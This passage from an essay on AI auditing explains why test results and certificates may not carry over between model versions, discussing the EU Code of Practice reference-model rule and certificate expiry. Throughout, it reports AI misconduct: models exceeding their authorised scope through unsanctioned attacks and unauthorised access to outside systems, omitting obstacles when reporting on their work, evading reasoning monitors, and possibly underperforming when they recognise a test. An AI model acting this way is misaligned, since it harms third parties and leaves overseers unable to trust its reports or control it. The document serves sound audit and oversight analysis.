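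Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective for biological models with public weights, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Anyone can fine-tune such a model, so a test of the released weights may not apply to the versions people use.

Most small changes probably do far less than these, but an auditor can't count on it.

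### The same weights with different software

Results can also change when the weights stay the same. Suppose Larkfield's auditor gives Coder a set of hacking tasks through a harness, the software that presents the tasks and passes on the model's actions. Coder might solve 60 per cent of the tasks with a basic harness and nearly all of them with one that better manages its context, the material available to it as it works.

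The lower score would be adequate for comparing Coder with a rival tested on the same harness, but it would greatly underestimate what a customer could get the model to do. A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore has to specify the tools the model had. It should also give the computing budget, because AISI has found that raising the budget changes how capable a model appears to be.

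Test results also depend on who does the testing and what help they have. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, had 71 people try to make shopping assistants misbehave, both with and without help from AI. Their average success rate was 4.0 per cent without help and 14.2 per cent with it. If Larkfield's March testers worked without AI, a clean result may only mean that they didn't try the right attacks.

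AISI found that the phrasing of a user's message also affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation at each step.

Safeguards are particularly easy to misjudge because they can stay the same while the model changes. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It reported that models of the Astra class could evade these monitors when testers instructed them to. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading them in some tests. A finding that the monitors worked well on the older model would therefore have needed rechecking, even if nobody had changed the monitors.

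### An inability that lasted one model

The clearest evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from AISI's test of three OpenAI models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers tried to make it secure and planted no way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not take control of the network in any run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

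If a certificate had correctly described Sol as unable to break into a well-defended network, the same finding would have been badly wrong when reused for its successor, Astra.

The successes are limited evidence of what the models could do against real companies, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These limits do little to justify reusing Sol's result, since Sol was tested on the same network.

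Some inabilities did persist from one model to the next. The security firm Irregular ran its own set of hacking challenges on both Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model did better on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category. Reusing Sol's result for that category would have been accurate, but nobody could have known that without running the challenges again.

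### When two comparisons point in opposite directions

Developers often compare a new model with the one before it, and when the comparison is favourable they may be tempted to keep the old assurances. European rules give one such comparison a formal role. GPT-6 Astra shows how much the result of a comparison depends on the choice of test.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and counted signs of serious misbehaviour. It reported in Astra's system card, the safety-testing document that accompanies a release, that Astra showed roughly half as many of these signs as Sol. The company concluded that Astra was better at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

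AISI examined the same question before the public release and got the opposite ranking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated security exercises in which the model could attack unauthorised targets. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

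Both results can be correct, because a model can easily become better behaved on average and worse in one unusual situation. OpenAI's tasks resembled its staff's everyday programming. AISI's scenarios resembled recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during security tests, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block this kind of activity. A software firm that wants help with routine code would learn more from OpenAI's comparison, and a firm that tests other companies' security would learn more from AISI's. A buyer would also need to read beyond the launch announcement. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement omitted the unfavourable independent findings, although the system card described some.

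AISI also reworded its instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the exercise were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside that scope. A developer who rewrites the prompt after a bad result therefore has to repeat the test.

A new model can also create a new dependency. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, so the wording of that reply mattered to its results. The two older models never asked, so the wording could not have affected their results, and an auditor would have had no reason to list it as a dependency.

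AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior in response. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation in its own alignment tests. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, even repeating the test exactly may not show how it will behave with customers.

### One developer, one model released and one shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Later that month it said it had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported on its own work.

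If an auditor had examined OpenAI's pipeline in August and found it sound, the finding would have been the same for both models, so nobody could have used it to predict that only one would reach the public. At best, it would have supported a claim about the process, for example that OpenAI tests whether its models stay within scope and that someone has the power to stop a release.

The decision on GPT-6.1 is some evidence for that claim, because a release procedure that never stops anything may be a formality, and this one stopped a flagship product. But the public explanation doesn't show whether the two models faced the same standard. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 wasn't as good as it wanted, which could mean that the model missed a written limit or that executives felt uneasy about it.

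An auditor with access to the records could find out whether the limit existed before the tests and how GPT-6 Astra scored against it. If OpenAI tightened the limit after the incidents that summer, GPT-6 Astra might fail the new version of a test it had passed, and customers already using it would want to know. A pipeline audit is well suited to questions like these.

The audit would also need to examine how the model was used before the release decision. Holding back a release protects the public, but the developer's own staff and systems may already be using the model. Gomez and colleagues note that outside auditors have mostly not examined such internal use.

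On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. That sounds a lot like one of the complaints about the shelved GPT-6.1. The two problems may or may not have the same cause, but anyone who had read about GPT-6.1 would have known to check for this one in the new models.

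### Faults that affect several models at once

If the GPT-6.2 models share a weakness, the pipeline that produced them is an obvious possible cause. According to the card, both models also became less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. Similar problems in two related models suggest a common cause but don't prove it.

The cause was clearer in a case Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security reported that a misconfiguration had left a test environment, run by a third party, connected to the open internet. The fault was in the pipeline, which includes the testing infrastructure, so a single check of the connection would have protected outsiders from every model that ran there. Whether a model would take advantage of such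 a connection still has to be checked for each model.

Besides the chip-related bug, Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes a misconfiguration on some of its servers that corrupted answers from three models, Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, in the same few days. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The weights were fine, so testing them on correctly configured servers would not have revealed the problem.

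The best argument for auditing pipelines is that models from the same pipeline can share faults. Testers who examine one model at a time may record the same fault several times, or find it once and assume it is specific to that model. A single repair can also apply to several models. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, a measure that covers every model trained under it.

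But reuse also spreads errors when a shared part is faulty. Suppose Larkfield uses one grading script for all three products, and the script counts some dangerous answers as refusals. An auditor who tested the script carelessly and then reused the result would be wrong about all three products. Larkfield's evidence records should help, because they would show which results relied on the script. The misconfigured router in AISI's simulated network is a milder case. It did not make the results worthless, but anyone who reuses a result from that network needs to know about it.

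### Why a failure carries over more easily than a pass

A failed check on one model is often a better guide to its relatives than a passed one. Suppose a particular fault can arise in two ways. With probability *s*, a flaw in Larkfield's pipeline gives it to both Assistant and Coder. Each model also has a separate probability *u* of acquiring it independently. If a reliable test finds the fault in Assistant, the chance that Coder has it too is

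(*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*²) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*)

If a perfect test finds that Assistant does not have it, the chance for Coder is simply *u*.

With *s* and *u* both at 5 per cent, Coder starts with a risk of just under 10 per cent. A failure by Assistant raises this to about 54 per cent. A pass lowers it only to 5 per cent, because it rules out the shared cause but not Coder's separate risk. Real tests also miss some faults. If the test detects only half of all faults but never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the risk only to 7.5 per cent, while a failure still raises it to about 54 per cent.

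These invented figures assume the fault is uncommon. If nearly all of Larkfield's models had it, a pass would be more surprising and informative than a failure.

A failure also establishes more about a single model than a pass does. One reproducible dangerous answer proves that the model can give dangerous answers. If a model gives 1,000 harmless answers to independent requests, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At a million similar requests a day, that rate would produce 3,000 dangerous answers.

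AISI's test on the simulated network fits this pattern. Sol could not break in, but GPT-6 Astra could, and so could GPT-6.2. This is only one case of an inability not carrying over and one of an ability carrying over. Abilities can also decline. According to thezvi, the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than their predecessor on some biological tests.

An inherited failure is therefore a reason to investigate, though the developer may have fixed the problem. If Larkfield wrongly assumes that Coder has Assistant's fault, it wastes a few days on testing. Wrongly assuming that Coder shares Assistant's good behaviour is much worse, because customers may find a problem before Larkfield does. A sensible rule would treat a failure as unresolved in every related model until the developer shows that it no longer applies.

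### Keeping the test when the result has lapsed

A check marked "Redo" in the table can usually reuse parts of the earlier test, and much of the work in a good test goes into designing it. AISI built its simulated network with help from SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. After that, the median run cost $429 in computing with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, not including the staff who interpret the results. Larkfield's auditor can likewise reuse the questions, grading rules and pass mark from March to test the new model.

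Keeping the test fixed also makes the results comparable. Irregular could attribute the difference between Sol and Astra to the models partly because both faced the same snapshot of its challenges. Old attacks are worth keeping for a similar reason. The four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked. For that, the auditor has to save the whole sequence of messages, not just a summary of what went wrong.

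Old tests can become less informative, though. If the questions leak into the training data, a high score may reflect memory. Both Astra models solved AISI's network in every completed run, so it can no longer show which of two very capable models is more likely to succeed, although it can still measure time and cost. Some models also get better at recognising tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's card, so the same test may give weaker evidence about the newer model.

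When a test needs replacing, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same set of models. AISI did this with two of its simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. This comparison shows whether a lower score comes from a weaker model or a harder test.

The collection also has to grow. AISI designed its Astra scenarios around things that had already gone wrong. It thinks the method could work on a much larger scale, but warned that a full assessment has to find failures that no earlier model has shown. If Larkfield's auditor only repeats the March tests, the new model could pass them all and still do something that nobody thought to test for in March.

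## Treating a new model as no riskier than one already assessed

A developer that has thoroughly assessed one model would like to do less for the next one if it seems no more dangerous. The European Union has the most developed rule for when that is acceptable. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set it out in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025.

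The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's web page about the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

That chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. It covers "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that such models could cause through their capabilities. Developers must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the developer has to identify its risks, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body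 that oversees these rules.

### What the developer has to show

The rule lets a developer skip some of its duties if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a new model might qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

An older model can be a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three criteria:

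1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication. Otherwise, its developer must have completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and delivered a Model Report to the AI Office.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the older model's design, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, safeguards and "affordances" (such as its tools and access). The Code presumes this for a company's own models. It also presumes it for another company's model if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
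3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three criteria of its own:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state-of-the-art, and the developer must run them under the Code's rules for model evaluations. It may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
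3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another one or carry out all the duties it skipped.

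In these comparisons, "model" means a single version of a model. Under the Code, the same weights with different tools or safeguards can count as two versions. A favourable comparison for Larkfield's chatbot would therefore not cover its API, which has lighter filters.

### What a qualifying model is spared

| Duty | For most models | For a model that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk | Not required for a risk on which it qualifies |
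| Access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning | Not required for a risk on which it qualifies |
| Updated Model Report every six months (Measure 7.6) | Applies to a company's most capable models | Not required if it qualifies for every risk identified |
| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Required where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

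A company whose models all qualify does not have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework either. The exemption in Measure 10.2 is less precise than the others because it does not specify whether the model has to qualify for every risk or just one.

The developer still has to do most of the work. It must identify and analyse the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and maintain its safeguards. After release, it must monitor the model, report serious incidents and update the Model Report if its reasons for thinking the model safe no longer hold. The Model Report must also explain how both the new model and the reference model meet the criteria.

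METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains sample wording for companies that want to use the rule. It is written for a hypothetical developer and follows the criteria closely. The developer promises to fully assess any risk for which the new model does not qualify, to watch for unexpected behaviour, and to revisit its conclusion if new information emerges.

But the template also allows "lighter-touch evaluations" of a qualifying model, which the Code does not include among its exemptions. Under the Code, lighter tests are additional checks at points during a model's life and do not replace the full assessment before release. The template is also looser about the reference model, because it counts only doubts that come from incident reports or monitoring after release. Under the Code, a bad laboratory result could also be reasonable grounds for doubt. METR warns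 that the template may not fully adhere to the Code, so a company that copied this part should check it against the official text.

### Three models released together

Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes the kind of case the rule is for. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), he imagines that Anthropic trains its large, medium and small models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, he says, it will have "very few specific things to do" for them. That is a little optimistic, because the Code still requires a lot of internal work.

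Suppose Larkfield does the same with three new models called Large, Medium and Small. Large solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, Medium 45 per cent and Small 30 per cent, and they rank in the same order on the other benchmarks. All three have the same tools and filters. Once Larkfield has completed the full assessment of Large and delivered its Model Report, Larkfield has a good case that Medium and Small qualify.

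Timing could still be a problem. The AI Office can let a developer send an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. On a literal reading, Large could not be a reference until the full report had arrived. Larkfield therefore could not use that delay and also release all three models on the same day under the rule.

**New tools.** Suppose Small can also execute commands on a customer's computer. Larkfield has to consider whether this creates a new way to carry out cyberattacks, and run the hacking tasks with the tool switched on. Small may no longer qualify as no riskier than Large for cyber risk, though it could still qualify for biological risk if the tool makes no real difference there. Larkfield could also assess a version of Large with the same tool and use that version as the reference.

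**Weaker safeguards.** Suppose Large answers 1 per cent of dangerous biology requests and gets 80 per cent of those answers right, while Small answers 20 per cent and gets 50 per cent right. For every 100 requests, Large gives 0.8 correct dangerous answers on average and Small gives 10. On a benchmark of biological knowledge, Small would easily pass as no riskier than Large, because it knows less. But it should fail the third criterion, because it would be much more useful to an attacker who could not get past Large's safeguards.

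**A higher score on one benchmark.** Suppose extra training on code raises Small's score on the hacking tasks to 63 per cent, three points above Large. If each model attempted 200 independent tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6.5 points below Large to 12.5 points above. If Larkfield could dismiss the three points because the measurement is so imprecise, a smaller test would make it easier to qualify. The required safety margin should instead apply to the top of the interval, so that Larkfield has to ask whether it could accept a model that scored 12.5 points above Large.

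Some margin is necessary, though. If two equally capable models take five independent benchmarks with no ties, the new one will score higher on at least one about 97 per cent of the time. A rule with no margin would therefore disqualify almost every new model that was only as capable as its reference.

### Was the reference properly assessed?

The rule depends on three premises: the reference model's risks are acceptable, the benchmarks track the risk, and no unmeasured difference makes the new model more dangerous. In the notation used earlier, an error in the first premise contributes to *e*, and an error in either of the others contributes to *d*.

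The first premise is weakest for models that were on the market before 10 July 2025, which can be references even if nobody has assessed them to the Code's standard. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. Campos complained that o3 and Gemini 2.5 had reached users well before their system cards came out, and he was unsure whether Google had run its evaluations before release. The date exemption should matter less each year, because a new flagship will usually outscore a model from 2025 and so fail the comparison, but the exemption could still help a new small model.

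A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, but that does not guarantee that anyone outside the company tested it. Its developer can go without external evaluators if it searches for them early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint qualified ones. The AI Office must receive the Model Report, but the criteria do not require it to approve the report, so in some cases only the developer has judged the reference model safe.

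### Do the benchmarks track the risk?

METR notes that benchmark scores have no clear relationship to a model's capacity for real-world harm. This matters less when comparing models, because Larkfield only needs to know that a model with a lower score is not more dangerous, rather than how much damage a model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks could do.

Even that can fail when a benchmark is too easy. If Large and Small both solve every task, they look equal, even if one would do much better on harder tasks. AISI's simulated network already has this problem with the two Astra models. A developer could argue over whether such a test still counts as state-of-the-art, because the Code sets no score at which a benchmark becomes too easy to use.

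A model can also score low because its developer put little effort into testing it. Suppose engineers spend weeks finding the best prompts and tools for Large, which gets 60 per cent, and one afternoon on Small, which gets 50 per cent. With the same effort, Small might have got 70 per cent. The Code requires developers to try hard to bring out a model's abilities, but a company that wants Small to qualify has a reason to stop early.

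A model could also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. The Code lists this as a form of deception, and developers have to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of it. This is a particular problem when comparing models because the newer model may be better at recognising tests than the reference, as GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be compared with GPT-6 Astra. The new model could then appear less risky than it is because it recognised the test and hid what it can do.

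METR's template also has an example of a safer way to use similar scores. A model that performs about as well on biological benchmarks as certain models whose developers took special precautions would count as dangerous unless better evidence showed otherwise. As with inherited faults, wrongly treating a model as dangerous does much less harm than wrongly assuming that it is safe.

### Could an unmeasured difference matter?

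Capability benchmarks reveal little about what a model tends to do. Small might be worse than Large at hacking but more willing to ignore instructions, particularly if it has had different fine-tuning. If Small's size makes it much cheaper to run, someone could also use thousands of copies to send personalised propaganda, even if each message was slightly less persuasive than one from Large. The Code lists running many copies at once as a possible source of risk, so a careful developer should consider it under the third criterion.

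That criterion covers only differences that the developer knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect, and a company that looks less closely will find fewer of them. Outside evaluators might notice what the company missed, but a qualifying model is exempt from their tests before release, and they lose their guaranteed access afterwards. This is the rule's most serious flaw, because the exemption excludes some of the people best placed to discover that a model doesn't qualify for it.

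The AI Office could read the company's justification carefully. It receives the Model Report even when the public gets no summary, and it can ask for more samples from the evaluations. But it would be checking evidence that the developer had chosen and produced.

### When each model is compared with the last

The Code does not expressly forbid chains of comparison. Larkfield could assess one model fully, qualify a second by comparing it with the first, and then a third by comparing it with the second. Larkfield would need to have put the second model through the full assessment, but the exemptions seem to allow this without external evaluation.

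Suppose Larkfield compares each new model with the one before it and treats a gain of up to two percentage points as negligible. The original model solves 40 per cent of the hacking tasks, and each of the next five solves two points more than the last. All five pass, but the fifth solves 50 per cent. If Larkfield had compared each new model with the original, the second would have failed because its gain was four points.

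Unmeasured differences can also build up. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious risk that the comparison misses, the chance that at least one of five steps does so is about 23 per cent. Comparing each new model with the original doesn't remove this problem, but it forces the developer to consider all the changes together. The Code could sensibly require every comparison to use a fully assessed, externally evaluated original as the reference.

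A chain also makes it harder to respond when someone finds a problem with the original. Larkfield would have six months to find a new reference for the second model or complete the missing work. If the second model lost its status only at the end of that period, the third could get another six months. Larkfield should not normally wait that long, because a serious flaw in the original may be enough reason to doubt its successors immediately. But even one six-month period is longer than the usual gap between major frontier releases.

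### Saving evaluators for the most capable models

The main argument for the rule is that there are too few evaluators to examine every model closely. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the chapter for about five to 15 companies, but they warned that the AI Act's threshold, which depends on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. If one external team examined Large, Medium and Small for each of the four main risks in turn, it would need 240 business days, compared with 80 for Large alone. When SecureBio gets four days with a model like Astra, it is hard to justify spending 160 days on two weaker models with the same safeguards, especially since someone looking for help with an attack would usually prefer Large.

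This argument is good when the new model is clearly less capable than the reference and otherwise very similar to it. Small's original score of 30 per cent, against 60 for Large, leaves plenty of room for error. The argument is much weaker if the new model scores almost the same as its reference or has different tools.

The rule also doesn't require Larkfield to spend the saved time on Large, so the company could pay for less external evaluation instead. One compromise would be to use 20 of the 160 saved days for spot checks on Medium and Small, with the outside evaluators choosing what to test. That would still save 140 days and give the company a reason to make its comparisons carefully.

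### Little public evidence of use

Web searches turn up no framework or model report from 2025 or 2026 in which a signatory cites the rule, but this is weak evidence that nobody uses it. A company has to justify the comparison to the AI Office but does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a qualifying model, so companies could be using the rule regularly without outsiders knowing. METR's template shows how a company might word its policy, but it isn't evidence that any company has applied it.

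Guidance from the AI Office on the rule is equally hard to find. The AI Office chairs a taskforce meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the taskforce's meeting of 17 July 2026 and does not mention reference models. At the meeting, the AI Office explained how developers could learn about risks from how people use a model after release, which would be useful for models that had skipped external evaluation.

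The meeting also covered the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks, which deal with whether to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The reference-model rule would not help a company in that position, since an unsafe model cannot be a safe reference.

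## Changes that end a certificate

Larkfield changes its products almost every day, so a certificate that ended with every change would seldom last a week. But if no change ended it, the hospital group could end up relying on findings about a chatbot that no longer exists. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes are material, meaning large enough that an earlier audit conclusion needs review. The conclusion may still be true, but nobody should rely on it until an auditor has reviewed it.

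Whether a change ends a certificate depends on its effect on the audit's conclusion, not on its size. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out the rules for changed products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. It notes that a change to one small part of a product may have far-reaching effects on assurance, while a change to many parts may have none. A new colour scheme for Larkfield's chatbot might alter 300 files without affecting any findings, but one edited number in a filter could let through ten times as many dangerous requests.

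### Expiry by date, by event or by monitoring

The simplest certificate has an end date. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. Anyone can read a date, but it has nothing to do with when the product changes. Suppose material changes arrive at random, *r* times a year on average, and a certificate lasts *T* years. On average, the share of its life that the certificate spends out of date is

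1 − (1 − exp(−*rT*)) / *rT*

With two material changes a year, a one-year certificate is out of date 57 per cent of the time. Shortening the term to three months reduces that to 21 per cent but requires four times as many audits.

A certificate can also end when a material change happens. If Larkfield reports nine out of ten such changes, and each report leads to a prompt review that also catches any earlier unreported changes, the 57 per cent falls to about 6 per cent. This depends on somebody knowing about the change and reporting it.

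That is difficult when the relying party rents its model from another company. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The experiment ran three times over 13 months and took 248,400 requests. By the second round, a year after the first, the providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn another from the route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but it gave founders from elite universities about four-fifths as much extra money as it had in the first round.

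The old models and their successors all gave more money to founders from elite universities in every round. A finding that these models favour elite graduates would have stayed true all year, but a measurement of how much would not. A vaguer finding lasts longer, but a regulator who has set a numerical limit can't use it.

The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they could edit at any time. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider missed its own deadline. The study recommends requiring providers to announce changes and labeling every response with the model version that produced it.

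Continuous monitoring depends less on the developer's honesty or memory than self-reporting does. Software could compare Larkfield's current settings with the certified ones every hour and run a small set of refusal tests every night. These checks might catch a change that Larkfield forgot to report, but they wouldn't reveal that the two people who ran incident response had left.

An audit conclusion can also become invalid when someone outside Larkfield publishes a new jailbreak, even if nothing at Larkfield has changed. The list of triggers therefore has to include outside events.

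### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues want to combine all three designs, checking each finding on a schedule that suits how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture, incident response and general security in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the API's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it. A slow-moving control may also deserve frequent checks if its failure would be disastrous.

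They call the resulting certificate a live certification. It would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. It would also define what counts as a material change. The company would warn the auditor of changes in advance. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it.

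The criteria are hard to write. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification, including how large a gain in capability would be enough. AI auditors have nothing comparable to the materiality thresholds that financial auditors use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a 2026 workshop on modelling AI risks generally agreed that a risk model should be updated after substantive changes, not only on a schedule, but did not agree on how often. Their examples of such changes included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the discovery that a core assumption was false.

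Without an agreed threshold, Larkfield and its auditor would have to set their own. They could decide, for instance, that a rise of five percentage points on the hacking tasks is material. The threshold would at least be fixed before anyone knew the next model's score.

### Six launches in 111 days

Such a scheme would have to cope with changes as frequent as Anthropic's in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list six new models for general use between 9 June and 28 September, an average of 22 days apart. The table adds some other changes from the same notes and shows three hypothetical ways of auditing them. Each assumes that an auditor finished examining the company and Fable 5 on 9 June.

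| Date | Change | Annual audit | Audit at each release | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 12 June | Access to Fable 5 suspended | Not covered | Not covered | Review of the cause |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 launched | Not covered | Covered | New behavioural tests |
| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 restored | Not covered | Not covered | Check of anything that changed |
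| 7 July | Claude can send email and edit files through Microsoft 365 | Not covered | Not covered | Tests of the new tools |
| 24 July | Opus 5 launched | Not covered | Covered | New behavioural tests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launched | Not covered | Covered | New behavioural tests |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 launched | Not covered | Covered | New behavioural tests |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 launched | Not covered | Covered | New behavioural tests |

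By the end of September, the annual audit's behavioural tests would have covered one of the six models. The audit's governance findings might still have been valid.

Auditing each release would have covered all six, but not on time. A single team that needed three weeks per model and started on Opus 5.5 the day it launched would have finished that audit on 13 October and the audit of Sonnet 5.5 on 3 November, 36 days after that model's launch. By then Haiku 5.5 would have been out, unaudited, since 7 October, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. The team would also have missed the new email tools, because they were released between two models.

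The mixed scheme would have covered everything in the table without examining the whole company six times. One team could manage six rounds of behavioural tests at one week each, but if each round took the 20 business days that evaluators often ask for, the mixed scheme would have a backlog too.

A model and its safeguards can also change at the same time. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions on the day it launched Fable 5.1. If harmful answers became rarer, an auditor would have to test the model with and without the new safeguards to find out why. Test results are easier to reuse when only the safeguards differ. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use, as having Fable 5's capabilities without its safety filters. Once an auditor had confirmed that, one set of capability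 tests could cover both models, while the safeguard tests would apply only to Fable 5.

### Reviewing a change after it is made

The Common Criteria procedure for changed products, called assurance continuity, starts with the developer:

1. The developer identifies the certified version and the evidence behind its certificate.
2. It describes every change to the product and to the environment in which it develops the product.
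3. It goes through the evidence item by item and works out what each change affects, such as the design documents, the tests or the analysis of vulnerabilities.
4. It updates that evidence, tests the changed product and reaches a conclusion about security.
5. It sends an impact analysis report to the authority that issued the certificate, which decides whether the changes are minor or major.

If the changes to a product are minor, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate and publishes a short report. An outside laboratory is needed only if the development environment has changed, and it checks only the affected parts. If the changes are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing any old results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.

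The rules set no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, but they give examples. Changing the hardware the product runs on is probably minor if the connection between the two stays the same. A new claim about what the product does is major, and a bug fix could be either.

A series of minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, tells developers to check the total change since the original certification as well as the latest change. This would prevent the gradual drift that chains of comparison allow under the EU's reference-model rule. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* also states that approval of a minor change does not extend the certificate past its original end date, so a developer can't rely on an old evaluation indefinitely by making small updates.

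None of this protects against new attacks on an unchanged product, which the rules cover separately through re-assessment. The laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis with current attack methods. If the product passes and the owner publishes the report, the certificate is extended. If the product fails and the owner keeps the report private, the certificate is archived. An owner who publishes a failure keeps the certificate, but the public can see the product's lower level of resistance. These details come from version 2.2 of the rules, but CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) shows that Sweden's scheme now follows version 3.1, from February 2024.

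To use a procedure like this, Larkfield would only have to analyse its changes afterwards, not predict them. It could do so for a new access rule or a rewritten incident plan. New weights would have to count as a major change for every behavioural result, because those results all depend on the weights as a whole. Even the example of new hardware is risky for AI, because the inference engine alone can change a model's test scores.

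### Approving a change before it is made

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the makers of some medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. After approval, the maker can introduce the planned changes without a new application for each one.

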